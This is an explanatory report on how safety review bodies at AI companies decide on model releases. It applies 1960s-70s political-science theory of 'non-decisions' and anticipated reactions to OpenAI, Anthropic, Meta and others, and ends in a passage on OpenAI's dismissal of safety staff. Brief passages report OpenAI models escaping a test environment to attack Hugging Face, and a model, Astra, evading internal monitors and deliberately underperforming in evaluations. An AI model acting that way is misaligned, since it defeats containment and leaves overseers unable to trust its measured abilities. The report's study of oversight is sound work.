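# Non-decisions in the safety review bodies of AI companies

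## Who reviews safety at AI companies, and who decides

Companies that develop advanced AI systems test them for dangerous abilities before release, and several have set up committees to examine the results. Some committees consist of employees, while others belong to the board of directors or include people from outside the company. Here, "review body" means any committee, board or council that examines an AI company's models, products or policies for safety or ethical problems.

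A review body works inside an ordinary corporate structure, in which shareholders own the company, the board of directors governs it, and the chief executive manages it. Directors can replace the chief executive, but many serve part-time and rely on management for much of their information. A committee can therefore review a model carefully while someone else makes the decision.

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has the best-documented safety review arrangements, partly because litigation and published agreements have made them public. This is not evidence that its reviews are better or worse than its competitors'.

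### Staff committees

OpenAI's staff committee is the Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders from different departments. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on the most severe risks, "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, appoints the members and the chair. Members serve for one year, and leadership may reappoint them. The group reports to leadership, which can reject its recommendations.

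OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group works largely from reports that the company compiles, and it may seek outside opinions but does not have to. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the experiments that OpenAI ran before releasing gpt-oss-120b, a model that users can download and retrain. The experiments were meant to show whether a malicious user could retrain the model past OpenAI's danger thresholds. METR's 17 recommendations went to OpenAI's researchers and the Safety Advisory Group. However, OpenAI had supplied guidelines on which recommendations were in scope, and a nondisclosure agreement required METR to submit its public account to OpenAI for approval.

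Safety reviewers also depend on the employees who produce the evidence. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. OpenAI denied this. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI preparedness team* that both sides agree senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for areas such as biological and cyber risk. OpenAI added that these leads all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Constantin thinks no single team has a complete view of the risks any more. If that is right, the head of safety or the Safety Advisory Group is the first to see the separate assessments together.

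### Committees of the board

Boards of directors usually hand some of their work, such as audit or executive pay, to small committees of their own members. OpenAI's board did the same for safety. OpenAI announced in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) that its Safety and Security Committee would become an independent oversight committee of the board. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The other members were Quora chief executive Adam D'Angelo, retired general Paul Nakasone, and former Sony general counsel Nicole Seligman.

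Company leadership briefs the committee on safety evaluations of major models, and the committee is in regular contact with the safety and security teams. The committee and the full board can together delay a release until the company has addressed safety concerns.

Since OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, the committee has belonged to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the operating company, OpenAI Group PBC. The restructuring followed agreements with the Attorneys General of California and Delaware, in which the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) counts 20 concessions. In 2026 the Foundation announced that Paul Christiano would join its board and the committee. Until 2021, Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. He is a senior adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and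 Innovation, where he will recuse himself from OpenAI matters and all model evaluations.

The committee is less involved with the product than a staff committee is, and its members do not owe their seats to the chief executive. Its weakness is that it gets its information from the managers whose decisions it oversees. It can demand further reports from them, but only if its members know what to ask for.

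### Outside councils, trusts and assessors

Companies also set up councils of outside experts. Most only give advice, and the company chooses the members and decides what to show them. In December 2025, OpenAI planned a Frontier Risk Council of experienced cyber defenders and security practitioners who would work closely with its teams (Coulton, 2025, *OpenAI*). A company can also end such a council at will. Google closed its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council in 2019, about a week after announcing it, when two appointments met strong opposition.

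Meta's Oversight Board has firmer powers, because its rulings on Facebook and Instagram posts bind the company. Meta funds the board through a separate trust. The board does not rule on the release of AI models.

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has an unusual outside body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which selects members of the board of directors and advises the board and the company's leadership. The Trust holds a special class of shares that lets it select directors. When Vas Narasimhan joined the board, Anthropic announced that directors the Trust had appointed now formed a majority. The trustees have no financial stake in the company, and they choose new trustees themselves. Anthropic announced that one of these new trustees is Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve.

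Through its power over board seats, the Trust can change who supervises management, which is more than most advisory councils can do, but neither of its roles includes a vote on a particular model. Trustees who thought a release unsafe would have to persuade the directors or, more slowly, replace them.

Outside assessors also provide evidence. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (16 November 2026) describes a pilot in which METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce work from a secure on-site environment to evaluate the company's safeguards, its monitoring systems and the alignment of its models. The protocols cover the scope of the work, disputes and publication. These organisations test and report, but a body with authority over releases still has to act on their findings.

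### A release review, step by step

OpenAI applies its Preparedness Framework to three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. The framework covers only "severe harm", defined as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Each area has two thresholds. A model at the "High" level significantly increases an existing danger and needs adequate safeguards before release. A model at the "Critical" level could create a danger with no ready precedent and needs safeguards during development as well.

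The review begins with tests, most of which are automated and have scores set in advance that indicate when a model may have reached a threshold. Testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, because a determined attacker might get around the refusals. They treat the result as a lower bound on what the model can do, since better techniques may later reveal more. If the automated tests are not enough, the company can use "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or attempts by human experts to get dangerous help from the model.

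The test results go to OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group in a Capabilities Report, along with any observations that affect how to interpret them. The group can conclude that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or it can recommend a deep dive. OpenAI calls for a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, including the quality of the tests, rather than a decision based on scores alone.

If the model has crossed a threshold, the group reads the Safeguards Report together with the Capabilities Report. The Safeguards Report describes the ways severe harm could happen, the protections against each, the evidence that those protections work, the remaining risk, and any notable limitations of the information. The group also considers how much risk other companies' models already create.

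The group then recommends release, more evaluation of the safeguards, or, if it finds them insufficient, stronger safeguards or a more restricted release. OpenAI wants these recommendations to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk.

At OpenAI, the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision on release and accepts any remaining risk. The Safety and Security Committee can review that decision and require information about it, and the board can reverse it. For major releases, OpenAI also commits to publishing its reasoning and the scope and results of its tests, with any redactions it considers necessary.

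Legislation has added a second layer of oversight. On 28 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on its duties under California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The framework sets a much lower threshold for serious harm, which includes a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. It also involves different people, with the directors of OpenAI Ireland Limited overseeing these risks for EU purposes and the legal department running the amendment process. Material amendments go to those directors and to the Safety and Security Committee for oversight.

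A recent case shows how much of this path outsiders can see. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had paused part of its training for two weeks and had determined on 7 August that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating, the first of its kind. The company had delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards, which it now judged sufficient. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September and summarized the evidence in its *Safety overview* (2026).

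The process led OpenAI to hold back training runs, tighten its security and limit access to the model's most advanced cyber abilities. But in all three announcements, OpenAI attributed the judgments only to "we". It did not say there what the Safety Advisory Group had recommended, who had accepted the remaining risk, or whether the board's committee had reviewed the decision.

The standard Astra had to meet is also hard to determine. OpenAI committed in 2025 to halt further development if a model reached the Critical level in cyber capability, until it had specified what safeguards would be adequate. It also expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. It promised a revision in August 2026, but no new version appears to have come out by early December.

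### The bodies in place in late 2026

Other companies have published less about their procedures. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine AI companies on evidence up to 3 June 2026. The Institute found that the leading developers had published fuller safety frameworks, but that these sometimes did not make clear who had the authority to decide. It also found that it remains unclear which internal body at Google DeepMind can halt a deployment independently of executive leadership.

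Google DeepMind has two internal councils. The Responsibility and Safety Council recommends whether a project should proceed and on what conditions, and the AGI Safety Council works with it on extreme risks from future systems that match or exceed human abilities across most tasks. Microsoft has the Aether Committee, which advises its leadership on AI. The public descriptions of these three bodies date from about 2023, so the bodies may have changed since.

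| Body | Who appoints the members | Formal power | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or designee | Recommends to leadership | Test results and company reasoning; employees can request a summary of recommendations |
| OpenAI: Safety and Security Committee | A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board | Reviews decisions; with the full board, can delay a release | Members and remit; no rulings on individual models known |
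| Anthropic: board of directors | Stockholders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Governs the company | Appointments |
| Anthropic: Long-Term Benefit Trust | The Trust itself | Selects directors; advises board and leadership | Roles and appointments; no published advice known |
| Google DeepMind: Responsibility and Safety Council | No public rule known | Recommends whether and how projects proceed | General role; no rulings known |
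| Google DeepMind: AGI Safety Council | No public rule known | Works with the other council on extreme risks | General role |
| Microsoft: Aether Committee | No public rule known | Advises leadership | General role; no published advice known |
| Meta: Oversight Board | Trustees whom Meta appoints | Binding rulings on content, not on model releases | Rulings on individual cases |

As far as is known, Meta has not named a standing committee that reviews its models before release. The Future of Life Institute credits Meta with a more detailed safety framework than before, but recommends that the company set up a way to audit it. The institute graded nine companies, and Microsoft was not one of them.

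### Where a question can drop out

When it released Astra, OpenAI disclosed that the model could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers instructed it to. It could also deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected. OpenAI said it took the trend seriously and was still investigating. An employee at some company might see a result like this and believe it should delay a release.

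The employee might say nothing, expecting the objection to fail. A manager might judge that the problem lay outside the categories under review. If the objection reached the safeguards report, it might appear as one limitation among several, and the staff committee might ask for another round of tests. The chief executive could approve the release as a whole without addressing the objection, and the directors might later receive a briefing that left it out. Each of these steps can look reasonable to the person who takes it. At which steps can a contested question disappear without anyone ruling on it?

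## What a non-decision is, and how to recognise one

In the 1960s, some American political scientists suspected that studies of city council votes missed the most important conflicts, because those conflicts never came to a vote. They called the result a "nondecision". In this report, a non-decision is an outcome in which a challenge to an organisation's practice never receives an open ruling, so the practice continues.

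The term "non-decision" needs a strict definition because anyone unhappy with an outcome can claim that the real question was suppressed. The political scientists who introduced the term revised their definition within a few years, and their critics thought the term useless for research. Both the revision and the criticism affect what an outsider can fairly claim about a safety committee.

### Where the idea came from

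The argument began with *Who Governs?* (1961), the political scientist Robert Dahl's study of decisions on urban redevelopment, public education and political nominations in New Haven, Connecticut. For each decision, Dahl recorded whose proposals had succeeded, whose had failed, and who had vetoed someone else's proposal. He counted the people with the largest share of the successes as the most influential. These were different people in different areas, so he concluded that no single elite ran the city. He also thought that almost any dissatisfied group could find a politician to speak for it. Scholars who took this approach became known as pluralists.

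Dahl could apply his method only where there was a decision to study. In *Power: A Radical View*, Lukes (2021) objects that Dahl examined only groups that had got a hearing. A group that gave up before it reached the council would not be counted even among those that lost.

E. E. Schattschneider had already offered an explanation for such absences in 1960. He argued that every form of political organisation favours some kinds of conflict and suppresses others, so that "some issues are organized into politics while others are organized out". He called this the mobilization of bias. An organisation's rules, norms and procedures can produce it without anyone acting in bad faith. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, has a threshold that an employee worried about a biological weapon can cite, but none for users becoming emotionally dependent on a chatbot.

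Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz turned Schattschneider's remark into a theory of power. "Two Faces of Power" (1962) accepted that people exercise power when they win a contested decision, but added a second face. A person or group also has power to the extent that it creates or reinforces barriers to the public airing of a conflict. Stone (2006) describes this as a third way between the pluralists and the scholars who believed that elites ran American cities. A politics textbook from SLCC, a community college, quotes the article's advice to begin with the dominant values and the "rules of the game", and to ask who gains and who loses from them, before looking at any formal decision.

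A year later, Bachrach and Baratz gave a fuller definition in *Decisions and Nondecisions* (1963), describing non-decision-making as the practice of limiting actual decisions to "safe" issues. In their account, a non-decision situation exists when dominant values, accepted rules, existing power relations or the instruments of force, alone or together, prevent a grievance from becoming an issue that calls for a decision. They distinguished this from "deciding not to act or deciding not to decide", because both of those are still decisions.

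Bachrach and Baratz took their example from a study of a small town that the researchers called Springdale. The school administrators had serious grievances, but they knew that rural values prevailed in the town, that few of its leaders were professionals, and that it traditionally settled every issue by unanimous vote, so they kept their complaints to themselves. Bachrach and Baratz acknowledged that the administrators had made a decision by keeping quiet, but the town's leaders never made one about the complaints.

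Critics replied that nobody could verify a non-event. In *Power and Poverty* (1970), Bachrach and Baratz answered with a stricter definition, under which a non-decision is a decision that results in the "suppression or thwarting of a latent or manifest challenge" to the decision-maker's values or interests. The decision-maker need not intend to exclude anyone, or even know that a challenger exists. Bachrach and Baratz wrote that simply supporting the established process tends to have the same effect.

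The book also set out the points at which a demand for change can fail. Those in power may stifle it before anyone voices it, keep it hidden, or block it before it reaches the people who could decide. If all that fails, they can still weaken or defeat it when the decision is carried out. In a model release, failure at this last stage might mean that the engineers never finish a safeguard the committee required.

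Under the 1963 definition, rules and habits could produce a non-decision without any specific act. Under the 1970 definition, an investigator has to find an act, such as a manager's refusal to put an item on an agenda. This makes a claim of non-decision easier to check, but it leaves out cases at AI companies in which a concern goes unaddressed because several people each followed the procedure. The 1963 definition suits those cases better, provided the investigator can still point to a real grievance.

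### How a challenge fails to reach a ruling

Knowt's *Power and Powerlessness*, a set of study notes on John Gaventa's book about an Appalachian valley, lists the methods. The most direct is force or the threat of sanctions. In a company, an employee who presses an objection might risk a poor performance review or a move to another project. A gentler method is co-optation, in which the organisation gives critics some reason to side with it. A company could offer a persistent critic a seat on an advisory council, which would give the critic more access and less reason to complain in public.

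Appealing to existing norms, precedents and procedures is probably the most relevant method of non-decision for a review body, because it looks like ordinary administration. A chair can say that an objection came in after the deadline, that it belongs to another team, or that the committee settled the matter for an earlier model. Each answer may be correct, but the objection still goes undecided if no other body takes it up.

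Sending a question to a committee for study can work in the same way. Bachrach and Baratz studied poverty and race in Baltimore. In Lukes's summary, the mayor and business leaders there deflected the demands of Black residents by making certain appointments, supporting certain welfare measures and setting up task forces to defuse the poverty issue. A task force can also be a sincere attempt to find out what to do. The difference shows later in whether its findings go to someone who must act on them.

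Finally, those in charge can change the rules to add new barriers against challengers or strengthen old ones. A company that removed a category of harm from its safety framework would not need to reject later objections about that kind of harm. Someone would have to answer for the removal, since it would itself be a decision, but the objections it later kept out would be harder to trace.

Jordan-Zachery argues in *Nondecision Making* that challenging the mobilization of bias means widening participation in decisions, which requires participants to know more. The right of OpenAI's employees to request a summary of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations is a small step of this kind, since an employee who reads the summary can see whether a concern is missing from it.

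### Crenson's study of air pollution

Matthew Crenson's *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971) is the best-known attempt to observe a non-decision. Crenson asked why many American cities with dirty air had failed to make a political issue of it. He first showed that the amount of pollution and the social make-up of the population could not fully explain why some cities took up the issue and others did not.

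He then compared two neighbouring steel cities in Indiana, East Chicago and Gary, which were equally polluted and had similar populations. East Chicago passed a clean-air ordinance in 1949, but Gary did not act until 1962. Gary had a strong party organisation and one dominant employer, US Steel, which had built the city. East Chicago had several steel companies and, when it passed the ordinance, no strong party organisation.

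US Steel seldom intervened in Gary's debate. In Crenson's account, its reputation for power kept the issue from coming up for a long time, because people anticipated how the company would react. When activists did raise it, they could not get the company to take a position. One of them recalled that executives would nod sympathetically and agree that air pollution was terrible, but never did anything one way or the other. "If only there had been a fight, then something might have been accomplished!" the activist said. The issue finally emerged largely because of the threat of state or federal action. The company still influenced the ordinance's contents without taking any action on it.

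To see whether this held more widely, Crenson analysed interviews with political leaders in 51 cities. Air pollution tended not to become a major issue where industry had a reputation for power or where industry stayed silent. A strong party organisation generally hurt the issue's chances too, since clean air offered few specific favours for party machines to trade. But where industry had a strong reputation for power, a strong party improved the issue's chances, because the party had an interest in bargaining for industry's influence.

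Crenson also found that one issue could displace another. Cities preoccupied with business and industrial development tended to ignore dirty air. Part of his explanation was that pollution control imposes specific costs on industry, which therefore resists strongly, while its benefits are spread thinly across the population. The same is true of many AI safety measures. Delaying a release costs a company revenue that it can estimate, while the benefit may be a slightly lower chance of an accident that harms people outside the company.

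The study is good evidence that a powerful organisation can affect an agenda without doing anything visible. Its comparison of Gary with East Chicago is less conclusive about the cause, since the two cities differed in both their employers and their party organisations. The larger sample helps, but interviews with political leaders are better evidence of how those leaders saw industry than of what industry did.

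The argument also depends on residents having wanted clean air. Lukes finds it more than plausible that people would prefer not to be poisoned, as long as clean air did not mean unemployment. In a city that depended on one steel company, some residents may well have feared that it did. A similar doubt applies to staff at an AI company, who may accept a risky release because they sincerely believe that a delay would let a less careful competitor go first.

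### Can anyone study something that did not happen?

Nelson Polsby, another pluralist, had stated the basic objection in 1963. Every event has infinitely many alternatives that did not happen, so a researcher needs a way to choose among them. Polsby was willing to count outcomes that a significant number of people in the community had wanted and not obtained, but not to let outside observers list important non-events without regard to what residents wanted or did.

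Wolfinger (1971), in *Nondecisions and the Study of Local Politics*, rejected the concept more completely. He argued that it rested on unrealistic assumptions about political life and required data that were hard or impossible to get. He also argued that even the data researchers could collect gave no sensible basis for conclusions about who held power. He thought political scientists were already studying the useful parts of the idea, such as the effects of different forms of city government, without needing the word.

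He was especially critical of the 1970 definition, which he wrote seemed to mean that a decision-maker commits a non-decision "every time he wins". He pointed to the Baltimore research, which counted both conservative appointments to city boards and liberal majorities on task forces as non-decisions. It also counted a business association's support for racial integration, on the grounds that this helped keep moderate and militant Black residents divided. If opposite actions all count as non-decisions, it is hard to say what evidence would contradict the theory.

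Silence was just as ambiguous. Wolfinger cited research in Seattle, where most of the big businessmen reputed to form the city's "power structure" favoured a proposed right-to-work law but were afraid to say so in public, and the measure failed. Fear of a reaction could also work against those in office. In Springdale, the village board gave in to a community club's demands once the club had gathered enough support, because board members did not want to face a rival slate of candidates. People may also stay silent for reasons unrelated to anyone's power. Wolfinger noted the economist Mancur Olson's argument that it can be rational to stay out of collective action, since one person's effort is unlikely to change the result.

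Debnam (1975), in *Nondecisions and Power*, accepted that the concept of a non-decision might point to neglected areas, but thought that ordinary analysis of decisions could already cover them. He also found that Bachrach and Baratz had confused covert control, where someone deliberately keeps an issue out, with the general effect of an organisation's rules by using one word for both. Rules may work against the people in charge as well as for them. Debnam was willing to connect inaction with power if a researcher could show that the inaction was intentional.

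In 1963 Bachrach and Baratz conceded that a non-decision is invisible, but argued that a latent issue and the mobilization of bias are both observable, so a researcher can study the effect of one on the other. In 1970 they added that there must be a grievance. If there is no conflict, open or hidden, the researcher must presume that people agree and cannot claim a non-decision. They admitted that they could not tell a genuine consensus from an enforced one when everybody appeared to accept the existing order, and suggested that only a philosopher could usefully analyse that problem.

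In their reply to Debnam, *Power and Its Two Faces Revisited*, Bachrach and Baratz (1975) made the more ambitious argument that in a reasonably stable political system, power belongs mainly to those who shape norms, precedents and procedures. Researchers who study only decisions take those procedures as given. Bachrach and Baratz also accused Debnam of contradicting himself by saying both that decision analysis could observe such acts and that the acts were unobservable non-events. In a note, however, they suspected that their own idea of people's interests was still too narrow, and credited Crenson and Lukes with pointing this out.

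Lukes wanted to drop the requirement of a grievance. He argued that the most effective use of power is to prevent conflict from arising, by shaping what people believe and want until they accept their place. He called this the "third dimension" of power. On this view, an absence of complaints proves very little. He also argued that power can be present even where it is hard to observe.

Lukes requires two things before a researcher can attribute people's contentment to power: grounds for thinking that they would otherwise have acted differently, and a mechanism that stopped them. For the first, he suggests comparing similar places, as Crenson did, or watching how people behave when the pressure on them relaxes, as Czechs experienced in 1968. What employees say after they leave a company is weaker evidence of the same kind, because people who leave may differ from those who stay.

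Lukes also argued that someone can exercise power without knowing its effects, if they could have found out what those effects were. A drug company that markets a dangerous drug has power over its customers even if its managers did not know of the danger, because they could have tested for it. He thought cigarette companies had no such power over smokers' health before anyone supposed that smoking might be harmful. An AI company that chooses not to run an available test is closer to the drug company.

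Wolfinger's criticism seems right about the broad uses of the concept. An investigator who counts every victory for management as a non-decision has learned nothing, and the Baltimore examples come close to doing this. Wolfinger is also right that a missing decision rarely shows who runs an organisation.

The problem of infinitely many non-events largely disappears if the investigator starts from an objection that someone made and asks whether anyone ruled on it. This is easier to do for a company than for a city, because a company's review bodies have members, agendas and documents, and its employees can often say when they raised a concern and with whom. Access is still a problem, since most of the documents are private.

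Lukes's extension is more useful as a warning than as a way to identify cases. A committee whose members all share the company's view of acceptable risk may never disagree about anything important, and outsiders should not treat that agreement as proof that a model is safe. But it is very hard to show that capable, well-informed engineers would have objected if their employer had not shaped their views, and they might be right about the model.

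### Other outcomes that look similar

A company can leave a dangerous practice in place in several ways, most of which are decisions. The way it happens affects who must answer for the result.

| Outcome | What happens to the challenge | Who can answer for it |
|---|---|---|
| Non-decision | Nobody rules on it, and practice continues | Nobody in particular |
| Bad decision | Someone rules on it and gets it wrong | Whoever ruled |
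| Open decision not to act | Someone considers it and decides to change nothing | Whoever ruled |
| Override | The review body recommends a change, and management acts against the recommendation | Management |
| Incapacity | The body lacks the authority, information or staff to take it up | Possibly whoever set the body's limits |

OpenAI's release of Astra was a decision, whether or not it was a good one, because the company judged the safeguards sufficient and published its reasons. If the safeguards later fail, critics can point to that judgment. If the chief executive had instead released the model against the Safety Advisory Group's advice, that would have been an override, but it would still have settled whether to release the model.

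Incapacity is harder to classify. The political scientists Allan McConnell and Paul 't Hart, in *Inaction and public policy* (2019), distinguish several reasons why policymakers do nothing. Some judge it better to wait, and some oppose intervention on principle. Others are constrained by someone else, lack the means to act, or never notice the problem. A safety committee that takes no position on a model because it has no access to the test results lacks the means to act, so it has not made a non-decision in any useful sense.

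Someone also decided what access the committee would have. If its members had asked management for the test results and never received a reply, their request would be a separate challenge, one that management could have ruled on. Meta's Oversight Board cannot rule on model releases, so its silence about them is not evidence of a non-decision, but Meta would need to answer a proposal to give the board that power.

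McConnell and 't Hart's last reason, failure to notice, also falls outside the definition. If nobody at a company thought of a risk before release, the company may have been careless or unlucky, but there was no challenge to suppress.

### A test with four conditions

The debate suggests four conditions for identifying a non-decision. They are stricter than either of Bachrach and Baratz's definitions, and an investigator can check them without knowing what executives were thinking.

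1. **There was an identifiable challenge.** Someone objected to a particular practice or plan, and there is evidence of what they objected to and when.
2. **A body could have taken it up.** Some committee, board or manager had the authority to rule on the objection and a realistic chance to learn of it.
3. **Nobody gave a ruling with reasons.** No person or body with that authority accepted or rejected the objection and said why.
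4. **Existing practice continued.** The company carried on with what the objector had challenged, including any release already planned.

The first condition meets Polsby's demand that researchers start from what people in the community wanted. A formal complaint is the clearest evidence, but a message to a colleague or a private note written at the time would also do. The Springdale administrators meet the condition only because researchers recorded grievances that the administrators had kept from the town, and without that record they would have seemed content to an outsider.

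This strict test excludes part of what happened in Gary. The city meets all four conditions once activists were asking for an ordinance and getting sympathetic nods. The earlier years, when US Steel's reputation kept people from raising the issue, do not qualify unless someone left evidence of a complaint. Crenson thought this earlier silence was part of the same exercise of power, and he may have been right. The test will miss such cases, but it also won't treat a company as suppressing an issue merely because nobody there has raised it.

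Authority alone does not satisfy the second condition, because a board cannot rule on something it had no way to discover. Directors who could have asked for the information can meet the condition even if they never asked. Lukes draws the same distinction between the drug company and the early cigarette companies.

The third condition is the hardest to apply in practice. A chief executive who approves a release has decided on the release but may not have addressed a particular objection to it. The executive has ruled on the objection if it appeared in the safeguards report and the approval explained why the risk was acceptable, but probably has not if the approval covered the whole package without mentioning the objection. Telling an employee that the concern is "very important" is not a ruling either, as the activists in Gary discovered.

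A company can make a ruling without publishing its reasons, and it may have settled a question in a meeting it never described. This limits what outsiders can conclude. For example, it is not publicly known whether anyone at OpenAI ruled separately on what Astra's ability to evade internal monitors meant for its release, so an outsider can call this an open question but not a non-decision.

The fourth condition needs a point after which waiting counts as an outcome, since a committee that received an objection last week is still considering it. A sensible choice is the moment when a ruling can no longer prevent what the objector feared. For a model that users can download, that is the day of release, because the company cannot recall the copies. If the model runs only on the company's own servers, a ruling may still be useful months after release, though it will come too late for any harm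 done before then.

A case can meet all four conditions without being a scandal. The objection may have been mistaken, and a proper ruling might have rejected it. Separate evidence is needed to show that anyone meant to avoid the question, or had a motive such as escaping blame.

### A hard case: Meta's chatbot guidelines

In August 2025, Reuters reported that Meta's internal guidelines for its chatbots allowed them to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. According to Reuters, the company's chief ethicist and its legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the guidelines. Meta confirmed that the guidelines were authentic. It removed the passages on children after Reuters asked about them, and a spokesman said those passages were erroneous and inconsistent with the company's policies.

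A large company had a practice that most parents would have objected to, and it continued until a journalist asked about it. Several departments could have stopped it. At first, this looks like the kind of failure Bachrach and Baratz described.

The guidelines were a decision because departments at Meta approved them. The guidelines told staff which replies were acceptable, so Meta had a written rule on this specific subject, and the departments that signed off can answer for it. Meta later said the passages were a mistake, but an organisation can decide something by mistake. Based on what Reuters reported, the guidelines were a bad decision, and a stronger review procedure would not necessarily have helped if the same people had applied the same judgment.

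People who approve a long document accept responsibility for what is in it, so their approval counts as a decision even if none of them thought about a particular passage. A lawyer, for example, might have read the sections on legal risk and assumed that someone else had checked the rest. It is reasonable to suspect this of many corporate sign-offs, and it would make the approval less thoughtful.

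If an employee had objected to the passage during drafting and asked for its removal, and the guidelines had then gone through every department without anyone answering the objection, all four conditions would hold for that objection, even though Meta had decided on the guidelines as a whole. To establish this, an investigator would need the drafts, the comments on them, and the names of the people who received the comments.

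## Anticipated reactions: concerns that staff do not raise

An investigator who reads the drafts of a document like Meta's guidelines can find only the objections that someone wrote down. An employee may have seen the problem and kept quiet. Here, an anticipated reaction is a person's choice not to raise an issue because they expect that doing so would fail or hurt them. This is the earliest point at which something can keep an issue from reaching a review body, and the body's members may never learn that the issue existed.

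### Friedrich's rule

The political scientist Carl Friedrich described a "rule of anticipated reactions" in 1937. Bachrach and Baratz used it in 1963 as a warning to researchers, with an example about the stronger party. A president who sends Congress only bills that most members will accept may see all of them pass. Someone counting victories would think the president powerful, although the president had adjusted to Congress. Jordan-Zachery applies the rule to the weaker party, who decides not to make a demand.

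An engineer at an AI company might not report a worrying test result. A safety team might recommend only mild safeguards because it expects management to reject stronger ones. The team would then have a perfect record of getting its recommendations accepted.

Bachrach and Baratz also showed why such behaviour is hard to interpret. They imagined an armed sentry who orders a man in uniform to halt. The man may stop because he fears the gun, or because he is a soldier who believes in obeying sentries and would have stopped for an unarmed one. Likewise, an engineer who raises no objection may fear the manager or may think the model is safe.

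The fear can also be mistaken. In a footnote, Bachrach and Baratz described "misanticipated reactions", in which someone grudgingly does what they think another person wants, then discovers that they misread that person or that no penalty was likely. A manager might have welcomed an objection that an employee held back. The review body would never hear that objection, even though nobody suppressed it.

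Roughly, speaking up looks worthwhile to an employee if *p* × *B* is greater than *q* × *C*, where *p* is the chance that the objection changes the outcome, *B* is how much the employee values that change, *q* is the chance of a penalty, and *C* is how bad the penalty would be for them. An engineer who sees a 5% chance of success and a 10% chance of damage to their career would have to value the change more than twice as much as they fear the damage. Some people speak up out of duty without making this calculation. But if *p* is close to zero, even a small risk of a penalty can keep someone quiet, so staff can stay silent even if the company has never threatened them.

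Most of these silences would fail the four-condition test for a non-decision, because they usually leave no record and give a committee little chance to learn of the concern. That chance depends partly on whether the company asks staff about concerns they have not raised.

### Interviews with ethics staff

Interviews can recover some of what people did not say at the time. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people about the obstacles to responsible-AI work inside technology companies. Most of them worked or had worked on responsible-AI programmes, at companies with between about 6,000 and several hundred thousand employees. Four worked in machine learning without an ethics role and gave the researchers an outside view of that work. The interviews lasted 30 to 70 minutes. The researchers also spent about 40 hours in 2022 observing talks,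 conferences and webinars.

The ethics staff mostly found their colleagues friendly, but ran into difficulty when a recommendation might delay a launch. Product managers controlled the time and money, companies rewarded staff for improving measures such as revenue or user numbers, and frequent reorganisations broke up the working relationships that ethics staff relied on. Few interviewees described a formal process for pursuing a concern, so its progress depended on how persuasive one person was, and that person took the risk of raising it.

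One interviewee, whom the study calls Sam, said that being "very loud about putting more brakes on it" was risky and "not built into the process". Another, Dave, had started the AI ethics work at his previous company. He left because he expected to have to be the whistleblower if a problem surfaced close to a launch, and he saw no protections for himself.

Other staff stayed quiet because they expected raising a concern to fail, rather than because they feared it would harm them. James, a doctoral student, interned at a company that depended on keeping users engaged. His team had to find evidence that the company would lose more money by leaving a harmful feature alone than by restricting it. He did not think he saw evidence that concrete while he was there.

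Some staff changed how they described their concerns. Kate said she very rarely used words like "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams, and instead offered to help them make a better product. This is a sensible tactic and may get many problems fixed. But if the team turns her suggestion down, the company has rejected an idea about product quality, and nobody has ruled on the ethical objection behind it.

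Many interviewees also mentioned Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist whose departure from Google in 2020 attracted wide publicity. They took her departure as evidence of the risk that people from marginalised backgrounds face in this field. One well-known departure can affect what staff at other companies expect, even if they know few of the details.

Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews. Many declined because of nondisclosure agreements, legal advice or worries about privacy, and four participants refused to be recorded. The most frightened people may therefore be missing from the sample, though people with a grievance may also have been more willing to talk. The study is good evidence that this fear exists and of how it works, but it cannot show how common it is. It mainly covers fairness and other harms from ordinary products, so it is only indirect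 evidence about reviews of biological or cyber risks.

A small minority of interviewees worked at companies with mandatory impact assessments, which sent any "sensitive use" of AI to a committee for approval. These interviewees usually liked the arrangement. Automatic referral means that staff do not need the courage to raise a concern themselves, at least about the kinds of problem that the assessment covers.

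### The OpenAI dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate independently. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) quotes the company's first explanation, that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures".

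OpenAI repeated this on 9 October. According to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), it said a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that the company added that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no specific reasons.

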